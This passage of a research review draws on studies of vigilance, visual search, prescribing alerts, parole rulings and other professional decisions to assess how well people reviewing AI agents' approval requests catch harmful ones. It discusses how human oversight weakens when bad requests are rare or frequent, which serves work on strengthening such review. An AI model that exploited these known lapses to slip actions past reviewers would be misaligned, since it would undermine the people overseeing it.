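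Psychologists have argued ever since about what declines. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers raise their criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. One proposed explanation is the event rate, the number of signals and harmless events per minute. Event rate is the nearest laboratory equivalent of approval frequency. According to this proposal, a raised criterion causes most of the decline in detection when events come slowly, and sensitivity also falls when they come fast.

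Jerison and Pickett (1964), in *Vigilance*, kept the number of signals per hour the same and changed only the number of harmless events around them. People detected signals very well at five events a minute and poorly at thirty. This is much like a team adding low-risk requests to a fixed number of dangerous ones. Here too, either the extra work or the lower share of signals could have caused the drop in detection.

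In *Memory load and event rate control sensitivity decrements in sustained attention* (1979), the psychologist Raja Parasuraman reported that sensitivity fell over the watch when events came fast and the watcher also had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Someone reviewing approvals also has to compare each request with what they remember of the agent's task. But researchers usually count an event rate as high above about 24 a minute, and a developer whose agent asks before every command might see one request a minute. If the rates carried over directly, approvals would fall in the slow range, where the criterion is the main concern. They may not carry over, because a watcher judges a flash in a fraction of a second, while reading a command can take 15 seconds or more.

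Long sessions also appear to do more harm when signals are rare. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger, which happened in 2% to 36% of rows. When larger disks were rare, people detected fewer of them and raised fewer false alarms. Their criterion for reporting a larger disk rose over the session, and rose more when larger disks were rarer, but their sensitivity did not fall. If reviewers behave the same way, their willingness to deny requests would fall faster over a day of almost entirely harmless requests than over an equally long day with more bad ones.

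A third possibility, besides a changed criterion or a loss of sensitivity, is that the person sometimes stops paying attention. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who looks away or daydreams reports no signals and raises no false alarms during that time. In the data, this looks like a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity, even if the person judges exactly as before whenever they are paying attention.

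Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, looked for lapses in attention directly. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for the rest. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

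This is an important challenge to the view that people simply want more evidence when targets are rare, but it relies on people's own reports, and the experimenters could not control who daydreamed. It also doesn't explain the results of *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, in which people looked for a common target and a rare one in the same stream. A wandering mind should miss both at the same rate, yet people missed the rare one more. Both causes probably operate, and a short break would help only with wandering attention.

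### Alarms that are usually false

An approval request also works as an alarm, because it alerts a person to something that may need to be stopped. If 1% of requests are bad, 99% of these alarms are false.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, interrupted people during a demanding task with alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About nine in ten people responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, and the others responded to nearly all or nearly none. Matching the response rate to the expected share of true alarms is a poor strategy if the alarms all sound alike, because someone who answers a random quarter of them catches only a quarter of the real emergencies.

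A reviewer who matched in the same way would look closely at one request in a hundred. This might not be as bad as it is with alarms, because requests come with text, and a glance may be enough to pick out the ones that deserve a closer look. The danger is greatest when requests look alike.

Designers often have a program flag suspicious requests. *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies of aids that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. When an aid was right less than about 70% of the time, people on average performed worse with it than without it. The aid's reliability mattered more when people were busy, apparently because they then depended on it despite knowing it was imperfect.

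The 70% figure is an average over laboratory tasks, and whether a flag meets it depends on how common bad requests are. Suppose a program flags 95% of bad requests and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. If 10 out of 1,000 requests are bad, it flags about 59, of which only 9 or 10 are bad. The program classifies 95% of requests correctly, but about five out of six of its flags are false. A reviewer who responded like the people in Bliss's experiment would soon ignore most flags.

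### Reliable automation and lost practice

Just as people learn to ignore alarms that are often wrong, they can stop checking a system that hardly ever goes wrong, which researchers call complacency. The classic experiment is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They were supposed to step in when the system missed a fault. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very well with either system.

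That last result suggests that people could still check the gauges but had moved their attention to work that seemed to need it more. A developer who writes code while an agent works in another window faces the same choice between tasks many times an hour. A person whose whole job is reviewing requests has no competing work and may be less prone to this form of complacency, although the long watches described above carry other risks.

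Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether returning briefly to manual work would help people monitor an automated system. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, some people took over the gauges for ten minutes and then handed them back to the system. Afterwards they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had left it running throughout. The benefit lasted for the rest of the experiment, but less than an hour remained, so we can infer little about how often someone would need to do this over months of work. The result does suggest that a developer who occasionally does the agent's task by hand might review its requests better for a while.

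People also rely on an aid when it is wrong. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) gave people computer prompts while they searched mammograms for cancer. Correct prompts reduced the number of missed cancers, and wrong prompts increased it. Reviewers who rely on a risk flag may likewise check unflagged requests less carefully.

Asking as rarely as possible may not be best, because a person who gets one request a month may also judge it badly. There are two reasons to expect this, but neither has strong evidence behind it in the case of approvals.

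Low expectation is the better documented of the two, but it depends on the share of requests that are bad, not on the total number of requests. A team that asks only about its most dangerous actions sends few requests, and perhaps a third of them are bad. The reviewer then has good reason to expect trouble and, based on research on visual search, should have a high catch rate. When requests are few, low expectation is a problem only if almost all of them are harmless, as with a yearly form that everyone signs.

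The other reason is loss of practice. A person who seldom reviews an agent's work may forget what normal work looks like, or lose the skills needed to judge it. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes over those months may have contributed to the fall. It also measured the loss of a skill that the AI had taken over. The equivalent for approvals is developers who no longer write much code themselves, which can happen however many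 requests they answer.

### People checking AI output

In some recent experiments, people look for mistakes in the output of AI models, which is closer to approving an agent's actions than searching for tools or watching gauges is. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. In its evaluation, experts checked ratings, about a quarter of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. These figures give a d′ of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.7, so the experts leaned towards accepting ratings even though about one in four was wrong. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. The evaluation reports results for only one proportion of wrong ratings, so it does not show how well the experts would have done if one rating in a hundred had been wrong.

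*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of errors. It showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, each try would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Bids therefore fell as failures increased, but by only 6 cents, compared with a 20-cent fall in the tool's expected value. The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they caught its mistakes.

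In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the AI was wrong at least one time in ten. If 99% of an agent's requests are harmless, the harmful ones are rarer than the errors in any of the three experiments. The best evidence for rates that low is still the work on visual search, and applying it to agents is an inference.

### Requests that wait for an answer

An approval request stays open until somebody answers it, unlike a radar signal, which is so brief that an operator can miss it by looking away for a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between the brief signals in vigilance experiments and medical images, which remain visible until the reader moves on.

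This makes the findings on long watches a weaker guide to approvals. A reviewer who daydreams for a minute delays the agent but doesn't let a bad action through, because that requires pressing a button. However, waiting for an answer does not by itself protect against misses. The displays in the visual search experiments also stayed until people responded, yet people missed 30% of the rarest tools. Dewis and colleagues found that people who rarely saw a target also answered faster when none was present, despite having unlimited time.

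Stopping the work until a request is answered may even add to the pressure to approve. A developer who takes ten more seconds to decide holds up the agent, and perhaps colleagues who need the result. The experiments on search and watches did not include this pressure, since a searcher who took longer lost only their own time.

The experiments also involved a different kind of judgement from approving requests. Most of them tested whether people notice something visible, such as a knife or a larger disk. Their findings apply most directly to dangers that a reviewer would recognise if they looked, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, and provide little evidence about commands whose effects are hard to work out.

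Some misses may also happen because people press the wrong key by mistake. When "no target" is almost always correct, people get used to pressing that key and may press it before they have finished deciding. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct their previous answer and found that they often caught their own misses. An approval tool could likewise wait a few seconds before running an approved command, so that a developer who realises the mistake at once can cancel it. The delay wouldn't help a developer who never read the command.

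## What do records of medical alerts show?

The experiments described so far lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. Hospitals and clinics have much longer records because their prescribing software logs the warnings it displays and how clinicians respond. These records show how people behave in real work, but nobody collected them to study AI agents, so applying them to approvals is an inference.

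A prescribing alert appears when a doctor enters a drug order and the software finds a possible problem. The patient may have a recorded allergy to the drug, already be taking it, or take another drug that interacts with it. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a Sydney hospital where doctors had to acknowledge the alert before continuing with an order, which they could do by picking an override reason from a menu. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, where doctors clicked either "Override", which placed the order, or "Erase Order", which cancelled it.

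A medical alert interrupts a doctor's work, and overriding it lets the order go ahead despite a possible danger. An override is therefore much like the approval of a questioned action, while accepting the alert, which means stopping or changing the order, corresponds to a denial. A clinically appropriate alert, meaning one that points to a real problem for that patient, corresponds to a bad request. However, the doctor has just written the order and presumably thinks it is right, while a developer judges something that an agent proposed.

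### Why most overrides are not errors

Clinicians override most alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which clinicians at a teaching hospital and 36 primary care practices overrode 81% of 158,023 allergy alerts. *Universal Patient Identifier and Interoperability for Detection of Serious Drug Interactions* reports an override rate of 73.5% across 242,646 alerts for serious drug interactions. The 23 studies in the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* had average override rates between 46% and 96%.

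These rates are less alarming than they would otherwise be because alerts often don't point to real problems. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert suited the patient's condition and whether the treating physician had responded well. They judged only 28 alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate. Physicians overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, and the reviewers considered 340 of those overrides justified.

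Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 alerts that physicians often overrode and left out drug interactions, so the 7.3% does not apply to medical alerts in general. But *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found a similar figure, with about one interaction alert in eleven justifying action before the patient's next regular visit.

The Seoul data also allow a rough estimate of how well physicians told good alerts from bad ones. The physicians heeded 13 of the 28 appropriate alerts, a catch rate of 46%, and wrongly heeded between 8 and 14 of the other 354, a false-denial rate of 2% to 4%. These rates give a d′ between 1.7 and 1.9 and a *c* of about 1, so the physicians could distinguish the two kinds of alert fairly well but tended strongly to override them. The estimate is imprecise because with only 28 appropriate alerts, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere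 between 30% and 65%, and because the reviewers often disagreed about which responses were appropriate. Both rates are also probably too high, since nearly half of the cases came from alerts that the software had logged as heeded.

Even counting overrides is difficult. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020), Yoo, Lee and colleagues used order logs from the same emergency department and found that physicians had overridden 64% of 102,887 alerts. The later review found a rate of 93%, partly because it checked whether physicians who withdrew an order placed the same one again within 48 hours, and many had. In the review's sample, the log showed 200 overrides and the medical records showed 355. An AI agent's log would be misleading in the same way if a developer denied a command and approved an identical one a minute later.

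A doctor can also act on a warning without changing the order. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose (27%). *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) points out that such promises require a further step after the override. If the doctor forgets that step, the override log doesn't show the error.

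Other evidence suggests that physicians do not override alerts purely by reflex. In Yoo and colleagues' data, they overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill, as one would expect if they took more care when more was at stake.

Still, many overrides are mistakes. Slight, Seger and colleagues (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 2013) reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, and judged 32% of the overrides inappropriate. In Baysari and colleagues' survey, four of the 33 doctors who answered the question said they never read the alerts, and nine said they always did. So few of the hospital's doctors took part that these answers are weak evidence about the rest.

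### Overload or desensitisation?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether clinicians who receive more alerts respond to fewer of them. They analysed the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 reminders. The reminders recommended care such as a vaccine or a cancer screening, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record.

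The researchers compared two explanations of alert fatigue. The first was cognitive overload, in which clinicians get so much information that they struggle to pick out what matters. If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more patients, more complex patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts. The second was desensitisation, which is essentially habituation. If that is the cause, a new alert should become less effective after its first months.

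The results for reminders supported the overload explanation. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19% of them. With each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms, such as a drop from 20% to 14%. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The number of visits a clinician handled per year made no difference, but it is a poor measure of how rushed each visit was because some clinicians may have worked part-time.

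Six new reminders ran long enough to test for desensitisation, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them. That reminder recommended flu vaccines for patients over 65, and the researchers think acceptance fell because more patients had already got the vaccine elsewhere later in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

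This is weak evidence against habituation. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so clinicians may already have been habituated to the format before a new reminder appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study that did find a decline. In Embi and Leonard (2012), the response rate to alerts asking clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

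The evidence for overload also has weaknesses, because the study compared clinicians with each other and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians whose patients have more illnesses get more reminders and may have less time for each. The researchers adjusted for the average number of illnesses, but other differences probably remained. Clinicians who received an additional drug alert per visit accepted reminders 91% more often, although they should have accepted them less often if every interruption added to overload. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took, explains this. Such a difference could also have affected the main result.

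Cause and effect may also be reversed, with ignored reminders leading to more reminders and more repeats. A clinician who ignores a vaccine reminder is likely to see it again at the patient's next visit, while one who orders the vaccine is not.

A third possibility is that clinicians ran out of time to do what the reminders recommended. A clinician who gets 3.2 reminders per visit and accepts 19% of them acts on about 0.6. One who gets 4.2 and accepts a 30% smaller share, or about 13.6%, also acts on about 0.6. The data would look like this if every clinician had time for the same amount of additional care per visit and judged each reminder equally well. Denying an agent's request takes much less additional work, if any.

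Drug alerts resemble approval requests more than reminders do, but the study provides little evidence about the effect of their number. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall, and it showed no clear relationship with the number of drug alerts per visit. No one checked which overrides were appropriate. Ancker and colleagues cite a small study in which Miller and colleagues (2011) did check this, for interaction alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This study was also observational, but it links the number of alerts to mistakes, not just to overrides.

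### Ranking alerts by severity

Hospitals that change their alerts can provide better evidence about causes. One influential idea is to rank alerts so that clinicians can tell dangerous interactions from minor ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. Only one of them displayed alerts differently according to severity. Across 71,350 alerts in 2004 and 2005, clinicians accepted 29% at the hospital that ranked its alerts and 10% at the other.

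The difference was greatest for the most severe alerts. Clinicians accepted 100% of them at the hospital that ranked its alerts and 34% at the other. But the first hospital used hard stops for these alerts, which prevented clinicians from going ahead with the order, so the 100% rate doesn't measure their judgement. The moderately severe alerts are more informative. Clinicians accepted 29% of them with ranking and 10% without, which suggests that ranking helped. However, the study compared two hospitals at the same time, so differences in staff or patients could also explain the gap.

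Even when alerts were not ranked, clinicians accepted the most severe ones more than three times as often as the moderate ones. They must have read at least some of the alerts or already known which combinations were dangerous.

*Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues) examines a Boston health system that replaced its own record software with a commercial product. After the switch, interaction alerts that interrupted clinicians became six times as frequent, and clinicians became less likely to accept them. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but a new record system also changes much else, including how alerts look and when they appear.

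### Switching alerts off

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview stopped displaying drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. A 2019 study compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of alerts that clinicians accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

Some orders triggered several alerts at once, which made it impossible to tell which one a clinician was responding to. The researchers therefore analysed orders with a single alert separately:

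| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number that clinicians accepted fell from 398 to 175. Removing the intermediate alerts could have caused both changes even if clinicians responded to severe alerts exactly as before. Suppose each period had 4,461 severe alerts and clinicians accepted 175 of them. The other 14,756 alerts in the first period would then be intermediate, and clinicians would have accepted 223 of those, or 1.5%. Removing them would be enough to raise the overall rate to 3.9%. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they had been able to compare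 severe alerts alone.

The alerts that the hospital left in place are a better test of whether fewer interruptions made clinicians more attentive. Clinicians accepted duplicate alerts at the same rate as before and allergy alerts at a lower rate, although greater attention should have raised both rates. The comparison isn't perfect, because some orders that used to trigger an interaction alert as well now counted as having a single alert. The hospital also may not have removed enough alerts to change clinicians' habits, since roughly one order in six still triggered one.

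The same arithmetic affects a result that Ancker and colleagues cite as evidence of overload. After a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Before the change, the pharmacists accepted 7 of every 100 alerts. If the hospital had removed 50 alerts that they always overrode, and they had still accepted the same 7, their override rate for the remaining 50 would have been 86%.

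The Bayview paper cites two earlier attempts to reduce alerts, by Del Beccaro and colleagues (2010) and Schreiber and colleagues (2017), in which the acceptance rate did not change. It also cites two studies that found no association between the number of alerts and how often clinicians accepted them. These results count against the idea that clinicians judge alerts better when they receive fewer. If a hospital removes mostly alerts that clinicians would have overridden, the acceptance rate should rise even if clinicians behave as before. A flat rate suggests either that clinicians did not become more responsive or that the hospital removed alerts they had found as useful as the rest.

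In before-and-after studies, the effects of other changes can also be mistaken for the effect of removing alerts. At Bayview, the first period ran from August to January and the second from January to June, so the hospital's trainee doctors had several more months of experience in the second. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 21% of the before-and-after studies it covered accounted for seasonal influences.

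### Counting dangerous prescriptions instead

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested software that alerted doctors only to drug combinations that experts considered high-risk in intensive care. It measured how often patients received those combinations. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) set out the trial's stepped-wedge design in advance. In this design, units switch to the new system at different times in a random order, so researchers can compare each unit with its own past and with units that have not switched yet.

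The trial covered 9,887 patients. According to the review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the tailored alerts led to patients receiving 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

Removing harmless alerts from the count can raise the acceptance rate by itself, but it can't produce this result, because the trial measured how many dangerous combinations reached patients. For this reason, and because the order of switching was random, the trial is much stronger evidence of a real improvement than the studies that counted accepted alerts.

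It is less clear that the improvement came from having fewer alerts. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. In the other four, the new system introduced them, which could have prevented dangerous prescriptions even if doctors were no more attentive than before. Comparing results only within the five units that already had alerts would better test whether removing low-risk warnings helps people respond to serious ones.

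Some patients need both drugs in a high-risk combination, and a doctor who prescribes them and monitors the patient closely may be making the best available choice. A count of high-risk combinations therefore still includes some orders that a careful reviewer would approve.

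## Do professionals judge worse when they have more cases to decide?

Prescribing alerts interrupt doctors during other work, but for parole judges, patent examiners and nurses on a telephone helpline, deciding cases is their job. Records show what they decided and often when. Researchers have used these records to test two claims that are easy to confuse: that judgement gets worse as a person makes more decisions during the day, and that it gets worse when the person has less time for each case.

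Most of the evidence comes from people doing their normal jobs. None of them were supervising AI agents, so applying the results to approval requests is an inference.

### Parole rulings between meals

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones adds up. The best-known evidence for it comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight judges made over 50 days. A judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, with two meal breaks that divided the day into three sessions.

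Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a meal break, the share returned to about 65%. These figures exclude the last 5% of cases in each session. When the researchers included only 80% of the cases in each session, the share fell by about 45 percentage points, so the size of the drop depends partly on a small number of late cases.

The researchers suggest that tired judges choose the easiest answer, which is to leave the prisoner in prison. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 minutes for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. When a person reviews an AI agent's request, the easiest answer is usually to approve it, because the work then continues. Tiredness would then lead the reviewer to approve more requests rather than fewer.

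The study measured how lenient the judges were, not whether their rulings were correct, because it had no independent standard for which prisoners should have been released. If the judges were too lenient at the start of a session, their later rulings could have been better.

### Lawyers, long cases and the order of hearings

The fatigue explanation works only if the cases heard early in a session were similar to those heard late. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They re-examined the data, collected another 227 decisions and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole.

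Suppose, for example, that judges release 50% of prisoners who have a lawyer and 15% of those who don't. If everyone with a lawyer goes first, the release rate falls from 50% to 15% during the session, even if the judge is equally alert throughout. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but they did not report whether it was still as large.

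In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) showed that the share of favourable rulings can decline during a session even when cases come in random order and the judge never makes a mistake. He simulated 10,000 cases, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling. As in the real data, favourable rulings took longer. The simulated judge worked for up to an hour at a time and left any case that would run past the limit for the start of the next session.

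With five minutes left in the session, 12% of the favourable cases were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases the judge could still finish were favourable. The long cases left over raised the favourable share at the start of the next session to about 45%. The simulated rulings, plotted by position in the session, looked much like the real ones.

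Glöckner acknowledges that this cannot explain everything. It requires someone to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that the judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. Without such guesses, the simulated decline shrank to about 15 percentage points. Even that decline appeared only because he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done, and made each simulated ruling slightly similar to the one before it. Postponed cases also do little to explain the high release rate at the start of the day. He estimates that how the judges managed their time could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points.

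He also doubts that mental exhaustion could produce such a large effect. When 23 laboratories repeated an experiment on mental depletion with a total of 2,142 participants, they found an effect close to zero. A morning of hearings may be more exhausting than any laboratory task, but the near-zero result is still a reason to be cautious about this explanation.

Newer data from the same setting show a smaller decline. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that two of the original researchers co-wrote, the share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. The analysis covered 804 rulings, including the last cases of each session. Meier and colleagues report that neither lawyers nor judges' management of their time explained most of the decline. According to officials, the prison service set the order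 at random, which contradicts what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard in their interviews. The decline was probably real, but the famous drop to almost zero exaggerates it. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) warns against using "hungry judges" as an argument for AI in law.

The working paper comes closer to measuring whether rulings were right, because it tracks who later returned to prison. A prisoner's place in the session was partly accidental and affected the chance of parole, so the paper uses it to estimate how parole affected returns to prison. It estimates that raising the chance of parole by one percentage point lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. This implies that the additional refusals late in a session led to more returns to prison.

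The estimate implies that early release cut an affected prisoner's risk of returning to prison by 60 percentage points, but only about 50% of the prisoners who served their full term returned. The estimate is too large unless the affected prisoners had an unusually high risk. It also depends on the assumption that a prisoner's place in the session affected later crime only through the ruling.

### Nurses at the beginning and end of a shift

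*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) used calls to a Swedish medical helpline to compare tired and rested nurses at the same moment. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". The data covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. A journal had approved the predictions and methods before the researchers had access to these data, so they could not choose an analysis after seeing which one produced an effect.

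The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, since this takes less thought. They also predicted that tired nurses would give more urgent ratings, because an urgent rating is a safe choice when a nurse doesn't want to ask more questions.

Between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and handled about four. The system assigned callers to nurses almost at random, so both groups received similar cases. This comparison used 9,648 calls. Another 4,940 calls came from busy periods around breaks, when a nurse handled at least five calls in quick succession both just before and just after the break.

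Neither prediction came true. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. The researchers had designed the study to detect a change about half as large as one they had found among orthopaedic surgeons, such as a rise from 40% to 50% in how often nurses made a particular choice, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

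When the researchers compared ratings by time of day in an earlier set of calls, they saw a pattern that looked like decision fatigue but may have been misleading. People call about different problems at different times, so the ratings could change over the day even if the nurses' judgement did not. Comparing nurses who answered calls in the same half-hour avoided this problem.

This also calls for caution about *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), which analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline. The study tested whether nurses made more cautious referrals the longer they had worked since their last break, and reported that they did. The Swedish comparison has a stronger design and more calls, and gives little reason to expect the effect in every kind of repeated decision.

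However, Andersson and colleagues did not measure correctness either. A tired nurse might rate some urgent cases too low and some harmless ones too high. These errors could cancel out in the average, and the nurse might still choose the usual rating just as often. The nurse could therefore become worse at telling urgent cases from harmless ones (lower sensitivity, in signal detection theory) without any visible change in the overall ratings. Ruling this out would require knowing how ill the callers were.

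### Loan decisions with a known outcome

Banks eventually learn whether a borrower pays, which gives them a way to judge their credit decisions. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) studied companies' requests to change the terms of their loans. In March 2016, the bank's software decided 64,950 simpler requests. The study analysed 26,501 of the others, which 30 credit officers had decided at an average of 46 a day each. The officers refused most of these requests, approving 40%.

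For a typical request, the estimated chance of approval before 11 a.m. was 36%. It was about four percentage points lower between noon and 2 p.m., returned to roughly the morning level between 3 p.m. and 5 p.m., and then fell by nearly four points. The analysis adjusted for loan size, the borrower's credit rating, other known risks, and differences between officers.

The researchers then estimated what would have happened if officers had been as willing to approve requests all day as they were before 11 a.m. The officers would have approved another 569 requests, about 32 more loans would have been repaid, and the bank would have collected $509,023 more.

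This study measures repayment, so it is more informative about decision quality than a study of leniency alone. But the estimate assumes that approving a request makes repayment more likely. Borrowers repaid 53% of the loans with approved requests and 39% of those with refused ones. This gap could be partly because officers recognised better borrowers from information missing from the data. If so, approving the weaker applications would recover less money than the estimate suggests.

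The link to the number of decisions is also indirect. The bank recorded when officers registered decisions, but not when they took breaks or did other work. Approvals varied with the time of day, and fatigue is one possible reason, but this does not show that an officer who had decided 20 requests by noon would have judged better after deciding only ten.

### Patent examiners who get less time

The evidence that time per case matters is stronger. A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, which requires searching earlier patents and publications. Examiners at the US patent office spend an average of 19 hours on each application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used the office's promotion system to study what happens when examiners have less time.

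Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time allowed per application by roughly 10–15%, so an examiner who rises from a junior grade to a senior one ends up with about half the time. The researchers followed individual examiners through more than a million applications that the office finished processing between 2002 and 2012. As the time allowed fell by half, grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

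Several features of the system make it likely that changes in the time allowance caused much of this increase. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner should not receive better inventions than before. Examiners are promoted at different points in their careers, so the researchers could separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. Some pay rises leave the time allowance unchanged, which helped separate the effect of time from other effects of promotion. But nobody assigned time allowances at random, and a promotion may change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

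US patent examiners with less time grant more patents because the law requires them to grant any application they cannot give a reason for refusing. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner often has to find several earlier documents and explain how they fit together. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with less time searched less and rejected fewer applications as obvious.

Reviewers of approval requests are often in a similar position, because a developer who finds nothing wrong with a command will normally let it run. If the developer stops looking sooner, the catch rate falls, but the false-denial rate may stay the same.

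A higher grant rate does not by itself prove that examiners made more mistakes, so the researchers checked whether inventors with US patents had also obtained patents in Europe and Japan. The offices there apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After promotions that reduced examination time, inventors who obtained US patents were less likely to have also obtained European and Japanese ones. This suggests that at least some of the additional US patents were invalid.

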